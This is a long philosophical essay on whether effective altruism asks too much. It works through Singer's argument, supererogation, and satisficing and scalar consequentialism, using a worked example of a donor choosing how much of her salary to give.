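# Does effective altruism ask too much? Demandingness and the case for moral value by degrees

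## The charge and the reply in outline

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then doing it. The name also refers to the movement that has grown around this project since 2011. Its members compare charities, careers, and causes such as malaria, factory farming and pandemics, and put their effort where they expect it to help most. To show why these comparisons matter, MacAskill and Pummer (2020) note in *Effective Altruism* that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated the cost of preventing one malaria death with bednets at around $3,500, while the US government typically values a life at around $9.5 million.

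Few people object to comparing how much good different uses of money do, but critics complain that effective altruism takes the comparison too far. If a restaurant meal does less good than the bednets the same money would buy, and the same is true of the next meal, then someone who wants to do the most good seems to have very little left for herself. Roser, in *Demandingness, Grace, and Excited Altruism*, reports critics' claim that effective altruism rules out fancy meals, nice shoes and expensive birthday presents, and perhaps even gardening or starting a family.

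The demandingness objection holds that a moral view must be mistaken if it requires too great a sacrifice. Philosophers first aimed it at utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism. Consequentialists judge acts only by their results, and utilitarians measure those results by well-being. The objection became pressing after 1972, when the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries must give to the very poor until giving more would mean sacrificing something of comparable moral importance.

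### The objection, premise by premise

Tanyi (2015), in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, begins with two short stories. In one, an envelope on your desk bears the address of a reputable charity, and every dollar you own would produce more happiness there than anywhere else you could spend it. In the other, you are about to spend a pound on chocolate when you remember a charity that can do great things with a pound. Giving up one chocolate bar is nothing much. But the same reasoning applies to your next spare pound and the one after that, and if you follow it every time you end up very poor. A compressed version of the argument that Tanyi draws from such stories runs as follows:

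1. The moral view in question requires people to make very large sacrifices for strangers, such as giving away most of what they earn.
2. Morality does not in fact require sacrifices of that size.
3. A moral view is mistaken if it requires what morality does not require.
4. So the moral view in question is mistaken.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 3. Premise 2 needs a little care, because "too demanding" might only mean "more than I am willing to do". Norcross (2006) observes in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* that a climber who finds the sport too demanding can take up reading about mountains instead, but nobody can choose a moral theory to suit their stamina. The critic therefore has to mean that the duty does not exist.

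A utilitarian can reply that morality really is this demanding. Norcross thinks this reply is perfectly respectable. He points out that until recently moral common sense ranked women below men, so it may also be wrong about how little we owe strangers.

Other replies dispute premise 1. Some point out that people who give until they burn out do less good over a lifetime, so a sensible utilitarian leaves room for rest and pleasure. This only partly answers the objection. *The Demandingness Objection*, a chapter in an online textbook on utilitarianism, makes the same point but concedes that most of us could be doing more and that the theory stays demanding in practice. The alternative is to change the theory, either by lowering the requirement or by removing requirements altogether.

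When the target is effective altruism itself, one can also reject premise 1 by saying that effective altruism is not a moral theory. According to *Frequent questions & honest objections*, a page on the movement's website, it "doesn't tell you what you're morally required to do", and how much to give is up to the giver. MacAskill and Pummer likewise define it as a project and call it a category mistake to identify it with utilitarianism. But *Effective Altruism’s Underspecification Problem* records two uses of the term, one for the claim that one should do the most good one can, and the other for a project that people may take up with some or all of their resources, whether or not they believe they must.

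On the project reading, premise 1 is false of effective altruism, but only because the project includes no claim about how much people are obliged to give. A person can join it while believing that she is obliged to give away nearly everything. Berg (2024) complains that effective altruism lacks a clear, non-arbitrary standard for how much a person ought to give. Anyone who wants such a standard, or an argument that none exists, has to look to moral theory.

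### Required, permissible, wrong

Moral theories usually sort acts into three classes, called the deontic categories. Paying back a loan is obligatory, stealing a bicycle is wrong, and choosing tea over coffee is merely permissible. In 1958 the philosopher J. O. Urmson objected that this leaves out splendid acts that nobody could require, such as a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save his comrades.

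Such acts are called supererogatory, from the Latin for paying out more than is due. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) includes favours and acts of consideration as well as heroic acts. Driving a colleague to the airport at five in the morning is one example. A supererogatory act is better than some permissible alternative but not required, and it need not be the best act available, so driving the colleague only as far as the train station would also qualify.

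How much an act demands of a person affects where people draw the line between duty and supererogation. Norcross borrows the case of a doctor who hears of an epidemic in a remote village. If he can help only by going there at great risk to himself, most people would call going supererogatory. If he could save everyone by posting a box of tablets, they would call that his duty.

These categories rest on the notion of a moral reason, which is a consideration that counts morally in favour of an act. If your colleague will miss her flight unless you drive her, that is a moral reason to drive her. Moral reasons can be weaker or stronger, and you can have a good one without having a duty.

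McElwee (2022), in *Right and Wrong*, explains the extra force of a duty in terms of blame. Someone who breaks a moral requirement without an excuse deserves blame from others and ought to feel guilt, but neither is true of someone who passes up a supererogatory act. McElwee means fitting blame, which a person deserves for what they did whether or not blaming them would do any good. A mafia boss, for example, deserves blame even if reproaching him to his face could get you killed.

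Most moral philosophers treat "wrong" as a yes-or-no property. But height comes in degrees, and no exact height marks where tallness begins. The goodness of results also comes in degrees, since one outcome can be slightly or much better than another.

A yes-or-no property can still depend on a property that comes in degrees. McElwee borrows an example from Rob Lawlor, another critic of Norcross. The lengths of long jumps vary by degrees and alone determine who wins, but nobody wins to a degree. An exam with a pass mark works the same way. The pass mark is a threshold, which in ethics means the point on a scale of better and worse acts that is supposed to separate wrong acts from permissible ones.

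### One salary, four gifts

Suppose Ruth has $60,000 a year after tax and can give 0%, 1%, 10% or 50% of it to a charity that prevents malaria deaths at $3,500 each. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume these are her only options and the price stays the same however much she gives. Then $600 prevents about a sixth of a death, $6,000 prevents between one and two deaths, and $30,000 prevents between eight and nine.

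Consequentialists have three main ways of judging Ruth's options. V(a) stands for the overall value of the results of an act a, including her own loss.

- On the maximizing view, a is permissible exactly when V(a) is at least as great as V(b) for every available alternative b. Any act short of the best is wrong.
- On a satisficing view, a is permissible exactly when V(a) is good enough, that is, when it reaches some threshold t, which may lie well below the best. The threshold can vary with what the act costs the agent. For Ruth, put it at the value of a 10% gift, a figure Norcross also uses.
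- On the scalar view, the moral facts about the choice are the differences V(a) − V(b). An act is better or worse than its alternatives by some amount, and at the fundamental level no act is required, permissible or wrong.

| Ruth gives | Deaths prevented | Maximizing view | Satisficing view (10% threshold) | Scalar view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% ($0) | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Worst of the four |
| 1% ($600) | about 0.2 | Wrong | Wrong | Slightly better than 0% |
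| 10% ($6,000) | about 1.7 | Wrong | Permissible | Much better than 1% |
| 50% ($30,000) | about 8.6 | Required | Permissible and supererogatory | Best, and much better than 10% |

The maximizing column shows why people object. Ruth may give a tenth of her income every year, and the column still labels this wrong, just as it does giving nothing. Her 50% gift of $30,000 would also be wrong if we added a fifth option of giving 60% and it did more good overall. *Types of Utilitarianism*, from the same textbook, contains a starker case. Sophie can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at a still greater one. On the maximizing view, saving nobody and saving 999 are both simply wrong.

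The satisficing column is more lenient, but it labels gifts of $6,000 and $30,000 both "permissible", even though the larger gift saves nearly seven more lives. Only the last column shows how large the differences between gifts are. The difference between giving 10% and giving 50% is more than four times the difference between giving 1% and giving 10%, yet the satisficer treats all of it as optional.

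### Two claims about degrees

Consequentialists who aren't scalar can also care how much better one act is than another. A maximizer and a satisficer can both agree that Ruth's 10% is far better than nothing, but they also think that morality requires some acts. "Morality comes in degrees" can therefore mean that acts are better or worse by degrees, which all three accept, or that morality consists only of such comparisons, which only the scalar consequentialist accepts.

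The modest claim is that one can rank acts as better and worse, and say by how much. McElwee divides the scalar view into four parts and accepts three, which together make up the modest claim: consequentialists should rank all the available acts, should do more than sort them into deontic categories, and should give an account of how much better each act is than the others. Unlike Norcross, he rejects the fourth, which is that they should drop the categories from fundamental moral theory. He shows that the modest claim settles little, since people who keep the categories can accept it too. A satisficer, he notes, needs the ranking before she can draw a threshold on it, and the idea of a supererogatory act presupposes that some permissible acts are better than others.

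Support for the modest claim extends well beyond consequentialism, at least where only helping is at stake. MacAskill and Pummer defend what they call a minimal view: other things being equal, everyone has some reason to benefit other people, the reason grows with the size of the benefit, and it is strongest for the act that benefits them most. They argue that this view is compatible with Kantian, contractualist and virtue-based theories. The qualification "other things being equal" matters because many of these theories forbid stealing or lying even when it would do more good. Some consequentialists also dissent, since standard rule consequentialists judge acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results and do not rank acts by their own results. But Ruth is not stealing or breaking a promise, and the ranking of her four gifts is about as uncontroversial as anything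 in ethics.

So many people can accept the modest claim that it does not answer the demandingness objection. A maximizer can accept all of it and still require Ruth to give $30,000.

The strong claim is that the ranking is the whole moral truth about what to do. Norcross proposes that "we should reject the notion that morality issues demands at all." If he is right, premise 1 is false of his view, whatever sacrifice it specifies. The satisficer only changes the amount required. A critic can still object that $6,000 is too much for Ruth if she has three children, or too little if she has none. The satisficer has to defend that figure, while Norcross does not need to defend any figure because his view sets no threshold.

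The drawback of the strong claim is that it removes the demands that seemed reasonable along with those that seemed excessive, so Ruth does nothing wrong, at the fundamental level, if she gives nothing. The claim also covers cheating and killing. McElwee thinks that a morality without obligations is at least as hard to believe as one with extreme obligations. In *Morality by degrees*, Norcross (2020) softens the position somewhat by allowing that talk of right and wrong may have practical benefits, since many people find simple commands easier to follow than reasons of varying strength. The words stay in use, although the fundamental theory does not include them.

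The word "demand" can also be understood in different ways. Tanyi separates wrongfully demanding theories, which require sacrifices that morality does not require, from unreasonably demanding ones, which require sacrifices that people do not have decisive reason to make. The numbered argument above is about the former. Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, thinks the deeper worry is about reasons: a moral theory is demanding if it implies that we have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things. The strong claim removes every demand only if a demand is a requirement. On Case's account, dropping the word "required" may not make morality any less demanding for Ruth. The scalar view still ranks the $30,000 gift far above the others, and if the moral reasons for it outweigh her reasons to keep the money, she has most reason to give it.

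Mason, in *Degrees and Demands*, finds Norcross's idea that moral reasons come in degrees compelling, but argues that morality still makes demands, sometimes in degrees. On a related view, graded rightness, acts are right or wrong to a greater or lesser degree, so Ruth's $600 might be mostly wrong and a little bit right. Whether this makes morality any easier depends on how these degrees determine what she should do. Tanyi argues against Martin Peterson, who holds a view of this kind, that if people should do whatever is most right, they may still have to make a very large gift.

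Others leave the amount optional but defend a conditional obligation, which is a requirement that applies only if one does something optional. An example is "if you give, give where it helps most". Under this rule, Ruth would be free to keep her $60,000. But if she gave $6,000 to a charity that did a hundredth as much good as the one distributing bednets, she would be acting wrongly, even though giving nothing would not have been wrong.

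## 1958 to 2007: the duty to give, and attempts to limit it

### Acts beyond duty

Urmson's 1958 essay "Saints and Heroes" argues that the three deontic categories have no place for some of the acts people admire most. Besides the soldier on the grenade, Urmson describes a doctor who goes to work in a plague-ridden city. Pybus's 1982 reply, also titled *Saints and Heroes*, lays out Urmson's reasoning. These acts are not duties, because we could not tell the other soldiers that they should have jumped on the grenade too, or reproach doctors who stay at home. They are clearly not wrong, but "permissible" is too weak a word, because people who do such things deserve moral praise, while people who choose tea over coffee do not. Urmson concluded that moral theory needs a fourth category, for acts inspired by a positive ideal.

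Some philosophers thought Urmson had rejected the traditional three categories too quickly. *Professor Urmson on 'saints and Heroes'*, a 1963 reply, defends them and argues that he stated them less plausibly than he needed to. Pybus denies that supererogatory acts exist, and argues that the three categories can and should cover what heroes do.

Urmson also wanted to keep duty modest because he thought that duties serve to prohibit behaviour that would make life together intolerable, and that a basic moral code must stay within reach of ordinary people. If the code requires heroism, they may stop complying with any of it.

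### Singer's argument

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, disagreed about where duty ends. He was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all the world's donors together had given about £65 million. His argument, in outline, is this:

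1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving to famine relief, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death, and much of what they would give up, such as new clothes they do not need for warmth, is far less important.
4. So they ought to give, and it is wrong not to.

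Singer does not argue for premise 1. Premise 3 is a factual claim, and he answers several doubts about it, such as the worry that private giving lets governments avoid their responsibilities. Philosophically, the argument depends almost entirely on premise 2. By "comparable" he means that helping would not cause something comparably bad, involve doing something wrong in itself, or mean failing to promote a comparable moral good. This makes the premise easier for non-utilitarians to accept, since it never requires anyone to lie or steal for a good cause.

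Premise 2 is Singer's strong principle. He also offers a moderate one, on which we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He illustrates it by imagining that he walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, because getting his clothes muddy is insignificant and the child's death would be very bad.

Distance makes no difference under either principle, so a child ten thousand miles away counts as much as a neighbour's child ten yards away. Singer accepts that we may know better how to help people nearby, but thinks that relief agencies with local staff have mostly removed this advantage. The number of other people who could help makes no difference either. If several bystanders can see the child in the pond and do nothing, each of them still ought to wade in.

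Singer considers an argument that many people find natural: if everyone in my circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, and I have no reason to give more than others in the same circumstances, so I need not give more than £5. He replies that the first premise is hypothetical but the conclusion is not. It follows only that I would not have to give more than £5 if everyone else gave £5, and they won't.

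Singer's conclusion makes giving a duty, whereas most people treat it as charity. They thank donors for their generosity, and they don't feel ashamed of buying a new car instead of giving. Singer says that giving in this case is neither generous nor supererogatory, because failing to give is wrong. He does not deny that some acts are good but optional, and he leaves open whether we should redraw the line between duty and charity or abolish it.

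Singer replies to Urmson that the need to keep a society stable may explain why people draw the line where they do, but it doesn't justify the line, since morality has to look beyond the interests of one's own society. How much a moral code can ask before people give up on it is a factual question, and the answer depends on what people expect of one another. A proposal to give half of one's income sounds absurd where giving 5% counts as very generous. Singer adds that the worry about people giving up bears only on what we should require of others, not on what we ourselves ought to do.

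Giving What We Can's online guide to Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence and Morality" describes the essay as an inspiration for the modern effective giving movement.

### Where Ruth may stop

The estimated cost of preventing a death has changed since 2020, when MacAskill and Pummer quoted $3,500 for bednets. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) lists estimated average costs per life saved, for grants made from 2022 to 2024, of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for bednets. In trials, vitamin A supplements cut deaths among young children by 19% on average, but GiveWell now expects a cut of only 1% to 11% in the places it models. It still rates the programme highly cost-effective.

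At $5,500 per death prevented by bednets, Ruth's 10% gift prevents about 1.1 deaths a year and her 50% gift about 5.5. To see where she could stop under Singer's principles, suppose she gives in steps of $5,500, each preventing one death, and that a child's death is a loss of 1,000 units. Suppose also that she loses 2 units by making the first gift, and that she loses twice as much with each later gift as with the one before. The units are invented, but losses do grow roughly this way because people give up trivial things first.

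| Gift | Income left | Loss to Ruth from this gift |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $54,500 | 2 |
| 2nd | $49,000 | 4 |
| 3rd | $43,500 | 8 |
| 4th | $38,000 | 16 |
| 5th | $32,500 | 32 |
| 6th | $27,000 | 64 |
| 7th | $21,500 | 128 |
| 8th | $16,000 | 256 |
| 9th | $10,500 | 512 |
| 10th | $5,000 | 1,024 |

The strong principle requires Ruth to make nine gifts, totalling $49,500, because the tenth would be the first to do her as much harm as it prevents. Singer calls this stopping point the level of marginal utility, and admits that it would leave a donor in nearly the same material circumstances as a Bengali refugee. Harm to the donor's dependants counts too, so Ruth could stop sooner if she had children. She could also keep whatever she needs to stay healthy and keep her job, since losing it would reduce what she can give next year. Singer thinks the strong principle is the correct one.

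The moderate principle lets Ruth stop before the first gift that would require her to sacrifice anything morally significant. If the fifth gift meant that she could no longer afford to visit her elderly father, she could stop after four, having given $22,000. Singer does not say what counts as significant, and how much she must give depends on it. If a yearly holiday with old friends counts, she might stop after one gift, but if only health and family count, she might have to give more than half her income. Singer says that even this principle would shrink the consumer society, because people spend so much on trivia.

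The moderate principle is also weaker than it looks. Read literally, it releases Ruth from any rescue that requires her to sacrifice something of moral significance, however slight. If she had to break a small promise to pull the child from the pond, the principle would not require her to save the child, which hardly anyone believes. To reach the right answer in every version of the pond case, we need to weigh the sacrifice against the benefit, and that takes us back towards the strong principle.

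Ruth cannot fulfill the duty once and for all. Under both principles, her duty depends only on what she can prevent now and what she would have to sacrifice now to prevent it. Her past gifts matter only because they have left her with less money. After the first gift she faces the question of whether she must give again, and next year she earns another $60,000. If she follows the strong principle through a forty-year career at the same salary and prices, she will make 360 gifts.

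The demand would shrink if other people gave enough. Singer accepts this, because what others have given or will probably give affects how much good one more gift can do. But the need is very large. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, over four million young children die each year in poorer countries, mostly from preventable causes. On 30 November 2026 the funder Coefficient Giving announced another $3.5 billion for programmes that GiveWell recommends. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, notes that the money lowers the good done by each additional dollar, but does not expect it to close GiveWell's funding gap. Ruth's next gift may now prevent slightly less, but it will still do far more good than anything she gives up early on.

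### Integrity, saints and options

Philosophers who think something has gone wrong here disagree about what it is. In 1973, Bernard Williams objected to the way utilitarians have to think about their own lives. In his best-known case, which Tanyi quotes, Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to let Jim shoot one villager himself, in which case the other nineteen will go free. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will kill all twenty.

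A utilitarian says Jim must obviously shoot. Williams suspected this was the right answer, but he objected to the "obviously". He thought utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and treats what Jim does and what he fails to prevent as morally equivalent. He also thought it damages Jim's integrity, by which he meant the unity of a life built around a person's own projects and convictions. A utilitarian has to set aside the commitments he has built his life around whenever doing so would produce more good overall, as if they were just some satisfactions among many.

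The integrity objection concerns more than how much Ruth gives. Suppose that she has spent twenty years building up an amateur choir. If she is a utilitarian, she must regard the choir as one source of well-being among all the others in the world, worth keeping only while that maximises total well-being. She must see it this way even if keeping the choir is always the best option and she never has to give up a rehearsal. Tanyi therefore treats the integrity objection as separate from the demandingness objection, since a theory could ask very little of people and still require them to view their own projects impartially.

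But Sobel (2007), in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, points out that Williams's appeal to integrity persuades us only when a person's project requires her not to help others. If a project requires her to harm people, nobody thinks her deep attachment to it permits her to go ahead. The objection therefore depends on a prior distinction between harming people and failing to help them.

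Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, defines a moral saint as a person "whose every action is as morally good as possible" and describes two kinds. The Loving Saint finds her happiness in the happiness of others, while the Rational Saint wants the same things as everyone else but sacrifices them out of duty.

Wolf thinks it would be unattractive to be either kind of saint. Someone who spends all her time feeding the hungry has none left for Victorian novels or the oboe. Some good qualities conflict with sainthood even when there is plenty of time. A sarcastic wit requires some resignation about human faults, but a saint has to fight faults and look for the best in people. A saint can't justify elaborate cooking when the ingredients and labour could do more good elsewhere. She may keep playing golf if it happens to bring in a big donation, but that would be a happy accident. Wolf also wonders whether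 the Loving Saint ever loved fishing if she can give up a fishing trip without regret.

Some of Wolf's critics think she has the wrong picture of saints. Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints are not bland. St Francis was eccentric, many people have found saints offensively truthful, and an unusual capacity for joy is more typical of them than melancholy. Carbonell (2009), in *What Moral Saints Look Like*, looks at the life of a living moral saint and finds that it is not so bad.

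These replies may show that sainthood is more fun than Wolf supposed, but they do not remove the conflict between doing the most good and pursuing other things for their own sake. Wolf says common-sense morality does not hold that anyone ought to be a saint, so her complaint applies to sainthood as an ideal even when it is not a duty. She proposes that we understand accepting a moral theory in a way that does not commit us to making its ideal the ruling aim of our lives. Ruth could therefore have no duty to give away $49,500 and still face Wolf's question of whether she should want to be someone who gives it away.

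Other critics find it obvious that some sacrifices are optional, without appealing to integrity or ideals. Sobel quotes a case from the philosopher Tim Mulgan about a person called Affluent, who has already given a good deal to charity and now buys expensive theatre tickets instead of giving more. Most people think she does nothing wrong.

The judgment is widely shared, but it is hard to turn into a rule. The tickets cost no more than the clothes ruined in Singer's pond example, so the cost of this one choice cannot excuse Affluent. Perhaps her total sacrifice does, including everything she has already given. But suppose she passes a drowning child on her way to the theatre. If her past gifts excuse her from sending more money, they should also excuse her from wading in, and nobody believes they do. So either the child in the pond differs in some other way from the child without a net, such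 as being nearby or in an emergency, or the limit on sacrifice is not simply an amount.

### Four attempts to lower the threshold

Several consequentialists took the complaint seriously and tried to build a limit into their theory. Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), started from the thought that people naturally care about their own lives more than an impartial ranking does. He proposed to let them count their own interests at more than face value. Write O(x) for the good that an act x does for others, S(x) for the good it does for the agent, and M for a multiplier greater than 1. An agent may then do a instead of a better act b when

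O(b) − O(a) ≤ M × [S(a) − S(b)].

She may decline to do better when the gain to others is no more than M times her own loss, but she remains free to do what is impartially best.

If M is 10, Ruth must make her sixth gift, because she would lose 64 units and ten times 64 is 640, which is less than the 1,000 at stake for the child. With the seventh she would lose 128, which counts as 1,280, so she may stop after six gifts with $27,000 left. If M is 100 she may stop after three, and if it is 500 she need not give at all. The formula rightly lets people refuse great sacrifices for small benefits but not small sacrifices for great ones, though it does not determine the value of M.

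Shelly Kagan found a more serious problem. As Sobel reports it, Scheffler's multiplier permits doing harm as readily as allowing it. Suppose Ruth could kill a rich uncle and inherit enough to gain 110 units. With M = 10, her gain counts as 1,100 and his death as 1,000, so the formula permits the killing. Scheffler answered that consequentialists have other ways to put special stress on the harms that people cause, but Sobel doubts that this answers the objection. Scheffler could also add a ban on harming people, but he would need a separate argument for it.

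Michael Slote, who also coined the name "scalar morality", defended satisficing in a 1984 paper and a book the following year. Economists already used the word for firms that aim at a satisfactory profit rather than the largest possible one. In one of Slote's examples, a hotel manager gives a stranded family a decent room without checking whether a better one is free. Slote thinks the manager has done enough and that it would be odd to accuse him of acting wrongly. Philip Pettit replied that settling for a decent option makes sense when looking for a better one takes time and trouble. But he asked what reason the manager could have for choosing the worse room if he knew that a better one was free and that giving it to the family would leave nobody worse off.

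In 2006 Ben Bradley turned this doubt into a general objection. He argued that a satisficing rule permits people to prevent good for no reason. Suppose Ruth is the executor of a will that leaves $12,000 to the bednet charity, and she could block half of it, leaving that money in a dormant account. The remaining $6,000 would still do as much good as the 10% gift that counts as good enough. The rule therefore permits her to block the other half, although about one more child would die and no one would gain anything.

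A satisficer can escape this case by saying that people may fall short of the best only when doing better would require a sacrifice. The threshold then depends on the agent's sacrifice, as it does for Scheffler, which again raises Kagan's question of whether Ruth may also harm someone to avoid a sacrifice. Later satisficers have tied the threshold to willpower or blame.

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argued that the usual principle is wrong because it unfairly requires some people to do more merely because others do less than they should, not because its demands are too large. On his view, nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their part.

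Preventing four million child deaths a year at $5,500 each would cost roughly $22 billion. If 500 million people are about as able to give as Ruth, her share is $44. The cost per death prevented would rise steeply as the easiest cases ran out, but even at ten times the price she would owe $440, less than 1% of her income. Including the other effects of poverty would increase her share, but if everyone gave their share, hers would stay far below $49,500.

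Murphy revives the £5 argument that Singer rejected. Singer was right that its hypothetical premise cannot establish the conclusion by itself, but Murphy supplies the missing premise that other people's failures should not add to my duties.

Murphy's principle seems false at the pond. Suppose two children are drowning and two adults are on the bank. One adult walks away. The other, Ruth, saves one child, which is exactly her fair share, and could easily save the second. The principle does not require her to. Murphy can reply that we would be appalled by the character of someone who stopped there, even though she had broken no duty of beneficence. But most people think that she ought to go back into the water, and that the other adult's desertion makes this more urgent.

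Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, argues in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that the best moral code would limit the duty to give. He holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules that would have the best expected results if the great majority of people, roughly nine in ten, absorbed it as they grew up. Those results include the burden of teaching the code. A rule telling everyone to give until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped others would be very hard to teach, so the best code would ask for less. Hooker also counts a person's total sacrifice over a lifetime, so small gifts cannot add up to an unlimited demand.

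Suppose the best code requires people like Ruth to give 5% of their income. She gives $3,000 and may spend the rest as she likes. Even if she knows that another $5,500 would prevent one more death, the code doesn't require her to give it.

An obvious objection is that someone who cares about results should break a rule when doing so would do more good. Hooker can answer that he defends the code because of how well it fits and explains our considered moral judgments, not because of a prior commitment to maximizing good. The harder problem is that hardly anyone around Ruth gives 5%, and a code that would work well in a generous world may be a poor guide to ours. Hooker includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they must break other rules to do it. But four million preventable deaths a year look like a disaster. If the rule covers them, Ruth's duties become very demanding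 again, unless the cap on cumulative sacrifice applies here too. If the cap does apply, Hooker has to explain why it doesn't also excuse a generous donor who walks past the pond.

### Accepting the demands

Kagan concluded that no such limit has a good defence. In "Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?" (1984) and *The Limits of Morality* (1989), he argued against the moderate, his name for someone who accepts ordinary morality. The moderate thinks that we have options, which allow us to do less good than we could, and that there are constraints, which forbid us to harm people even for good ends. When the moderate defends options on the grounds that helping can require great sacrifice, Kagan replies that refraining from harm can too. Someone who could inherit a fortune by killing her uncle has to give up the fortune, and the moderate does not think this is too much to ask. If the size of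 the sacrifice were enough to justify options not to help, it would also justify options to do harm. So the moderate must show independently that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and Kagan argued that the usual attempts to show this fail.

A moderate may answer that the difference between killing and letting die is more certain than any theory about it, so failure to explain it is no reason to give it up. Kagan doubts that intuitions without a good rationale can support a philosophical position. But the argument that obliges Ruth to give away most of her salary also threatens a prohibition that many people regard as the firmest part of morality. If there is no difference between doing and allowing harm, the ban on killing one innocent person to save two others loses its usual support.

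Sobel asks what we count when we measure how much a moral theory demands, without trying to discredit the intuition that a theory can demand too much. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Consequentialists say that Joe must give her a kidney, and critics say that this demands too much of him. But Sally could also complain about the critics' morality, which permits Joe to let her die. She loses her life under their view, while Joe loses only a kidney under the consequentialist one. If the size of the loss is what matters, her complaint is stronger than his.

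Critics will reply that ordinary morality does not require Sally to die and merely permits others not to save her. Sobel agrees that this is what they mean, but the reply assumes that the burdens a theory requires people to bear matter more than equal or greater burdens it allows them to suffer. No consequentialist accepts that assumption, so anyone who does has already rejected consequentialism, and the demandingness objection cannot be the reason for rejecting it.

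Sobel then tries to restate the objection without this assumption. One version concerns the burden of obeying a theory over a whole lifetime. He grants that, as things are, consequentialism is much more burdensome to obey than its rivals. But he argues that counting only the burdens of obeying is like rejecting a tax code for its high taxes while ignoring what the taxes pay for. Another version is that consequentialism makes demands all the time, and we need what he calls a "Morality Reduced Weekend" from time to time. He replies that the people who go without help are also poor and sick at weekends.

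Murphy, like Sobel, has a low opinion of the demandingness objection, but he holds that only what a theory requires can count among its demands. Sobel replies by imagining a theory just like ordinary morality except that it lets everyone do whatever they please to Joe. The theory requires nobody to hurt Joe, yet he could surely complain that it asks too much of him.

The same point applies to the lower thresholds. When Ruth stops after six gifts instead of nine, she keeps $16,500 and three more children die. Scheffler's rule is less demanding only if we look at Ruth alone. *The Demandingness Objection* also compares her situation to war, when many people accept that morality can require citizens to give up their property and even their lives. If the number of lives at stake justifies this, Ruth's situation is not very different.

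Sobel's argument shows that a critic must defend the difference between requiring a loss and allowing one, not that Joe has to give up his kidney. Sobel says the critic must defend it on other grounds. That is open to question, because a judgment can be evidence for the distinction that explains it, as a fever is evidence of an infection. If people remain convinced, after hearing Sally out, that Joe may keep his kidney, that gives them some reason to think the distinction is real. Sobel is right that the distinction explains the judgment, but the critic may still argue from the judgment to the distinction. She cannot, however, present the size of Joe's loss as her whole complaint.

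Sobel includes the scalar view among the revisions proposed to make consequentialism less demanding, and his argument counts against adopting any of them for that purpose. If Sally's complaint is at least as good as Joe's, consequentialists don't need to lower or remove the threshold. If it is weaker, doing so would not correct their basic mistake. Anyone who wants to drop requirements from moral theory therefore needs a reason that does not depend on how demanding those requirements are.

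## 1985 to 2006: the argument for removing the line

If Sobel is right, the size of a requirement gives consequentialists no good reason to drop it. Norcross instead rejects requirements because he thinks nothing in consequentialism supports them. Consequentialists start with the goodness of results, which comes in degrees, and then add a rule that turns those degrees into a verdict of right or wrong. Norcross argues that this verdict adds nothing they have reason to care about. His view also avoids the demandingness objection, but only as a side effect.

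### Two remarks in Mill

John Stuart Mill expressed a similar idea in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he wrote that actions are "right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness" and wrong as they tend to produce the reverse. Read literally, this implies that if Ruth's $6,000 gift produces ten times as much happiness as her $600 gift, it is ten times as right, and that no particular sum turns a wrong gift into a right one.

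It is not clear that Mill meant this. He wrote about what actions tend to do, and tendencies belong more naturally to kinds of act, such as lying, than to a single lie. As Norcross notes, talk of tendencies could lead to rule utilitarianism instead. Elsewhere Mill seems to be a maximizer. According to *Mill's Utilitarianism*, an essay in his collected works, his test of conduct is whether it promotes happiness "to the greatest extent possible". But a reviewer of *The Blackwell Guide to Mill's Utilitarianism*, the volume that contains Norcross's paper, remarks that much of Mill's work is inconsistent with a maximizing standard. Norcross does not try to settle what Mill thought. He considers only one suggestion that the passage might contain, that an act is right if it is good and wrong if it is bad, and rejects it, partly because "right" and "wrong" would then add nothing to "good" and "bad".

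Later in *Utilitarianism*, Mill ties wrongness to punishment instead. We do not call an act wrong, he says, unless we mean that the person "ought to be punished in some way or other for doing it", whether by the law, by other people's opinion, or by the person's own conscience.

If rightness is proportional to happiness, each extra dollar Ruth gives makes her gift a little more right. But if wrongness depends on punishment, her 10% gift is wrong only if she ought at least to feel guilty for not giving more, and many people would say she has nothing to feel guilty about. A utilitarian who wants a threshold below the best act might therefore base it on facts about blame.

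Most later utilitarians followed neither remark. Norcross says maximization has dominated consequentialism at least since Henry Sidgwick, whose *Methods of Ethics* first appeared in 1874.

### From Slote's term to the 1993 paper

Slote (1985) named the alternative "scalar morality" in *Common-Sense Morality and Consequentialism*, which also contains his defence of satisficing. Norcross recalls in the preface to his 2020 book that in a graduate seminar he proposed dropping rightness, and that he learned Slote's name for the idea later that term.

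In *A Consequentialist Case for Rejecting the Right* (1993), Howard-Snyder and Norcross considered the ways a consequentialist might try to keep the word "wrong". She might say that wrongness comes in degrees, but then it is hard to see what calling an act wrong adds to calling it bad. She might accept this and equate wrong acts with bad ones. Howard-Snyder and Norcross reject this too, because they think consequentialists have no satisfactory account of what makes an act bad, as opposed to a state of affairs.

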